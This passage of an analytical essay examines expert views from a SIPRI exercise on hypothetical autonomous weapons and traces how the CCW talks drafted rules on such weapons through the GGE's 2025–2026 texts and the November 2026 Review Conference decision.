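Bruun acknowledges several weaknesses in the exercise. Most participants were IHL lawyers, so they often raised ethical objections but rarely explained them. Participants with more time and staff could prepare better. Discussing limits on a weapon may also make it seem normal, even to people who think it should not exist, although the form did let participants mark a weapon as off-limits. Bruun reports most results as "most" or "about half", without counts, and the group was so small that inviting a few different people could have changed the balance.

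### What the experts accepted

Most participants accepted using Alpha-100 against tanks in the empty zone. A tank remains a military objective throughout the search, so a judgement made at launch is likely to stay valid. Some would accept AWS only against military objects that are large, stationary and of significant military value, which would rule out most tanks in battle. A few objected to attacks on any crewed tank because they thought it dehumanising for an AWS to harm people, even indirectly.

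All the participants wanted much stricter controls for the pick-up trucks. More than half thought nobody should design or use AWS to attack objects that are military only because of their use. A truck's status may change after the weapon's launch, and some participants doubted that sensors could tell a turret from a civilian object of similar shape. Those who did not rule out such attacks thought the decision depended on the location, the target's military value and the alternatives.

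In the truck example, the weapon's accuracy rate also means little without knowing what else is on the road. The annex gives a single rate of 88%. If, for illustration, the weapon classifies 88% of both armed and civilian trucks correctly, then among 10 armed trucks and 90 civilian ones it would on average select 8.8 armed trucks and 10.8 civilian ones, so 55% of its selections would be wrong. With 50 of each, only 12% would be wrong. In SIPRI's scenario, drones had detected no civilians on the highway since the war began, and the case for using the weapon depends heavily on that remaining true.

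The participants split evenly over using Beta-100 against soldiers in trenches. Opponents thought the risk of killing someone who was wounded or surrendering was too high. Supporters answered that the user makes this judgement when she activates the weapon, and that existing practice allows some delay before the strike.

The defenders are right that an artillery shell can't spare a soldier who surrenders while it is in the air. But the shell lands within a minute or two, and Beta-100 may search for 20 minutes. Shortening the search also helps less than it does with tanks, because a soldier can surrender in seconds. Beta-100 scans for raised arms, but a badly wounded soldier may not be able to raise them. Several participants would have refused to use such a weapon on ethical or security grounds, even if IHL gave no strong basis for a ban.

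All participants rejected the scenario in which Beta-100 targeted civilians taking part in hostilities. Under IHL, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Beta-100 would infer an intention to use force from whether a person was armed and had an "offensive posture". Most participants pointed out that even people struggle to judge this in real time. A few might have reconsidered if the weapon had responded to actions such as shooting, but almost all thought that AWS should never target these civilians.

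Participants disagreed about whether forces may ever use AWS where civilians are present. Many would allow it only with live supervision and the ability to intervene, but Bruun notes that a weapon used this way would no longer meet the exercise's definition of an AWS. Others preferred tighter limits on time and area, or would make an exception for a target of high military value. The United States argues that autonomy can spare civilians and has said that a general ban could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective", though a commander with a more accurate weapon still has to know who is nearby.

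### Accuracy, learning and combinations

Many participants considered 85% accuracy too low in any setting. Others would accept it if they knew how the weapon failed, for example by hitting bare ground. Participants agreed that a weapon with a rate of 50% or lower would probably be indiscriminate everywhere. The truck calculation suggests that a single threshold is too crude, because the same rate can produce few errors in one situation and mostly errors in another. Test results can also overstate how accurate a weapon will be in use. Alpha-100's rate falls from 85% to 65% in cluttered surroundings, and Beta-100's falls to 65% at night.

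About half of the participants ruled out machine learning for recognising targets, even though it raised Alpha's accuracy from 85% to 95%. They argued that users could not understand such a system well enough to anticipate what it would do. The other half thought strict limits on time and area could make up for this. The participants split the same way on whether investigators could trace a violation to a person if nobody could explain the software's decision.

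There is a case for preferring the less accurate weapon, odd as that may seem. Test results are a good guide only to conditions like those in the test, and if nobody understands how a system works, it is harder to predict how it will fail elsewhere. That seems a good reason to restrict machine learning to familiar settings, but a weaker reason to ban it altogether.

Participants agreed much more about weapons that keep learning to recognise targets after launch, which nearly all of them considered off-limits. Only a few people at SIPRI's 2022 workshop had taken that view, but the two groups were different, so the difference is not strong evidence that experts have changed their minds.

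Bruun identifies three main sources of unpredictability: a target that is not military by nature, a place where civilians may be present, and a system that uses machine learning. Most participants found a scenario problematic, if not impermissible, when it had more than one of these. This supports her earlier suggestion that limits appear when states consider the questions together.

The threshold is less precise than it sounds, because the written scenarios give little evidence of how the experts would judge a weapon with exactly one unpredictable element. By these three tests, Alpha-100 had none, and every other version in the annex had at least two. Alpha's first variation, for example, introduced machine learning and nearby villages together. Changing one element at a time would test the threshold better.

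The experts agreed more easily on what users must know and do than on what to prohibit. They wanted users to know what triggers the weapon and how often it fails in different surroundings, and they wanted everyone involved, including developers, to have clear responsibilities. Bruun concludes that states may also find it easier to agree on limits and requirements than on bans. A ban on a type of weapon has to make sense in every setting, but for most of the versions SIPRI described, some of the experts would allow the weapon under certain conditions.

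## How far states have written answers into rules

Unlike the experts in Stockholm, who could leave their disagreements open, diplomats who want a rule have to agree on its wording, and any of the CCW's 128 parties can block it. Since the Review Conference of December 2021, most of their drafting has followed the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some AWS (the first tier) and regulate all the others (the second tier). Governments agree mainly on this outline and still disagree about what belongs in each tier, though Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, counts the approach as common ground among states.

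### Three ways to fill the tiers

The ICRC proposed its version in May 2021, six months before Bruun's post. It recommended banning AWS whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and AWS that apply force against people. For all other AWS, it recommended limits on the types of target, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature, and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also suggested keeping these weapons away from civilians and under the supervision of people who have enough time to intervene and switch them off.

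In 2023 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea submitted draft articles based on existing IHL. The first tier of articles covered weapons that were already unlawful to use, such as those that are indiscriminate by nature. The other articles set out measures to help users comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

In the same year, Argentina and other states, many of them Latin American, submitted a draft protocol that would have bound the states that joined it. It relied on the idea of "meaningful human control" and would have made weapons that operate without such control illegal, even if their effects were lawful.

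These proposals would treat SIPRI's two imagined weapons very differently. The ICRC would ban Beta-100 because it attacks people. The American-led articles would let a commander use Beta-100 wherever she could comply with IHL, the point on which the Stockholm experts disagreed. Its legality under the draft protocol would depend on whether launching a weapon that nobody can call off counts as meaningful control. Even Alpha-100 might not meet the ICRC's demand for supervision, because it is meant for places where radio links fail, though most of the experts accepted its use against tanks in an empty zone.

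In June 2024 Bruun published a post on the lessons of existing arms control agreements. The CCW's own protocols include examples of both tiers. One bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not the lasers soldiers use to measure distance. The mine protocol restricts mines, sometimes with numerical limits. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

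States have written time limits and failure rates into weapons law before. Doing this for autonomous weapons is probably harder, because a two-hour limit may be safe at sea but far too long in a town. That is a reason to set different limits for different settings rather than to set none.

### The human role in the draft of December 2025

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate reproduced in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Delegations could therefore draft rules without first agreeing whether they would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it.

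The *Rolling text* of the GGE on LAWS, dated 18 December 2025, has a first tier close to the American-led articles. This tier prohibits AWS that nobody can use in compliance with IHL, and any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The second prohibition resembles two conditions in the 2021 SIPRI study, which are that users can foresee a weapon's effects and keep them within the law. The text does not ban AWS that target people.

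According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a version from November 2024 still prohibited AWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the prohibition had become a statement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure compliance with international law. Both camps can accept that sentence, because it can mean either that people must always make the judgements, as the human-agency reading holds, or that people are needed until the technology improves, as the effects-based reading holds.

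The measures that follow are more specific, but they are only things states "should" do. On Bruun's question of who decides, the text calls for a responsible chain of command and for an assessment of legal obligations "by a human". At least one person therefore has to think about the law, who could be the commander who launches the weapon, a lawyer at headquarters, or perhaps even the engineer who wrote the target profile. The wording suits states that want several people to share the decisions, but it doesn't ensure that any of them weighs the harm to the clinic beside the radar.

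The same clause comes closest to the human-agency reading of what a machine may do, because it has a person make the legal assessment, however good the software is. It mentions the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, so a general legal opinion on the weapon would probably not be enough. But it does not require a separate proportionality judgement for each strike, and the person may rely on a program's estimate of casualties.

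Another clause says the weapon must be unable to "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Nearly all the Stockholm experts wanted something close to this for weapons that keep learning after launch. The word "significantly" leaves some room for argument, for example over a weapon that teaches itself to recognise tanks under camouflage nets.

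On the question of when, under the draft, states are to make sure the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting how long the weapon operates and how many targets it engages. The draft sets no maximum, so two days would count as a limit, as would Alpha-100's two hours. It also does not specify how old the commander's assessment may be when the weapon strikes, which was Bruun's question.

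The draft then calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can reach by radio satisfies the clause if it shuts itself down. In the dispute over live supervision, this wording favours states that reject a duty to keep watching.

Under the draft, states should limit the weapon's geographical scope, keep it within a "defined perimeter" and restrict it to "military objects". The draft gives no size for the perimeter and does not mention people who might enter it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats "military objects" as a limit to military objectives by nature. On that reading, the clause would allow an attack on a tank but not on a bus that soldiers were using temporarily.

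Bruun expected useful limits to appear when states combined her questions, but the draft hardly combines them. It lists measures without making one depend on another. For example, it does not require a shorter search where civilians are nearby, or a smaller area when the radio link fails. Only the term "context-appropriate" connects the measures, and each government decides what a context requires.

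### Bias, and software that is not a weapon

The December draft also asks states to reduce two kinds of bias "as much as possible". One is unintended bias in the system, including in its data. A weapon trained on pictures from one country, for example, may mistake farm tools in another for rifles. The other is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

A few months earlier, in an August 2025 post on the ICRC's blog, Bruun and Marta Bo argued that parties to a conflict must take "constant care" to address bias in military AI. The phrase comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires constant care to spare civilians in "the conduct of military operations". Military operations include more than attacks, so the duty can also cover software that only recommends targets, such as Lavender. The GGE's text concerns systems that both select and engage a target,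 so it does not cover that software.

This addresses the question Bruun asked at the end of her 2021 post, which was what the law should require of people whatever technology they use. The duty of constant care already exists, so states do not have to negotiate it. But Article 57 does not specify who must take care or how much is enough, so a government could claim to have met the duty after very little testing.

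### What changed before the GGE adopted its report

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair called it "a monumental result" of 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (United Nations). But Austria's delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced partly fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

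The restriction to military objectives by nature had disappeared by July, according to the ICRC. The report also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so "human" may now apply only to "judgment" instead of to both nouns. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Human Rights Watch had asked states to link "human" to both. The new order suits the United States, which had refused the term "human control" in March.

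Turkey accepted the report only after stating how it interpreted the phrase. Its delegate said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. If other governments interpret the phrase the same way, it adds little to what they had already accepted.

The final definition covers systems "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator, so a state can't avoid it by describing full autonomy as a secondary function. The chair also recorded that he understood "specific group of targets" to mean a group that people have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. By his reading, if people choose only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which objects to attack, it is still an AWS.

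SIPRI's workshop participants had disagreed over the same distinction, but the GGE used it to decide which weapons its text covers, not which attacks are lawful. The definition doesn't settle whether one legal assessment is enough for a whole category of targets.

Aurel Sari raises a different problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The definition refers to weapons and components "operating together", which could include a network where one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and any of several weapons fires. The combination may change from one attack to the next, so lawyers would struggle to say in advance what they have to review, and it would be harder to work out who is responsible for which part.

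### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to AWS and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It added that AWS could reduce the harm war does. Turkey opposed using the GGE's work as a basis for a binding treaty and did not want the report to hinder legitimate research and industry. In 2019, the United States had called existing law a comprehensive framework.

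New wording can also do damage if it restates an old rule in weaker terms, because governments may later rely on the weaker version. The GGE faced this problem with a paragraph on making, stockpiling and transferring unlawful AWS. The chair explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He deleted the paragraph. Switzerland, which wanted a basis for the next phase of work, told the same meeting that it would check whether the text weakened or qualified IHL.

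Austria replied at the preparatory meeting that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Bruun made almost the same argument in 2021, and Russia's own statement supports it. Russia called human control important for complying with IHL but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Two armies could then use the same weapon in opposite ways and both say they had kept control.

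The worry about wording is a better argument against a text that restates the law than against one that adds to it. In its August paper, the ICRC asked for a ban on AWS that target people and for targets to be limited to military objectives by nature. Either limit would give a commander a clearer answer than the general rules do. They would also rule out some attacks that may be lawful, such as the one on soldiers in trenches that half of the Stockholm experts would have allowed. But forces could still use AWS against missiles, radars and warships, the main targets of AWS today. The claim that autonomy can spare civilians is therefore a stronger objection to a general ban than to the ICRC's two limits.

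### The decision of 21 November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the report. By September, over 70 states supported using the GGE's elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research. Human Rights Watch found in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was enough to start negotiating a treaty.

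Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026) describes both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* and reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October. The Science Diplomat reported in "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026) that the United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

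The conference ended just before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session. According to The Science Diplomat, states agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw them up, but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, describes the outcome as a failure. It says a mandate to negotiate a treaty was lost because of Russian objections and replaced with a weaker one, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument.

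The experts now have to write an instrument, not only its possible elements, which is a real step forward in talks that began in 2014. But the states that wanted a treaty did not get a commitment to one.

A nonbinding text could still help with the problem Bruun identified if it recorded states' agreement on how IHL applies to these weapons. Courts and military lawyers could then use it to interpret the treaties. Statements like Turkey's make this harder, because a government that denies that a phrase sets any standard has agreed to little about how the law applies.

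States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did in the 1990s, when many governments thought its mine protocol was too weak and agreed on a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States and China never joined that treaty and are not bound by it, and a treaty on AWS might have the same gap. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, posted on 3 December 2026 on the blog that published Bruun's argument five years earlier, calls for states to reconsider a ban on AWS that target people. Under the new mandate, states could add such a ban only by consensus.
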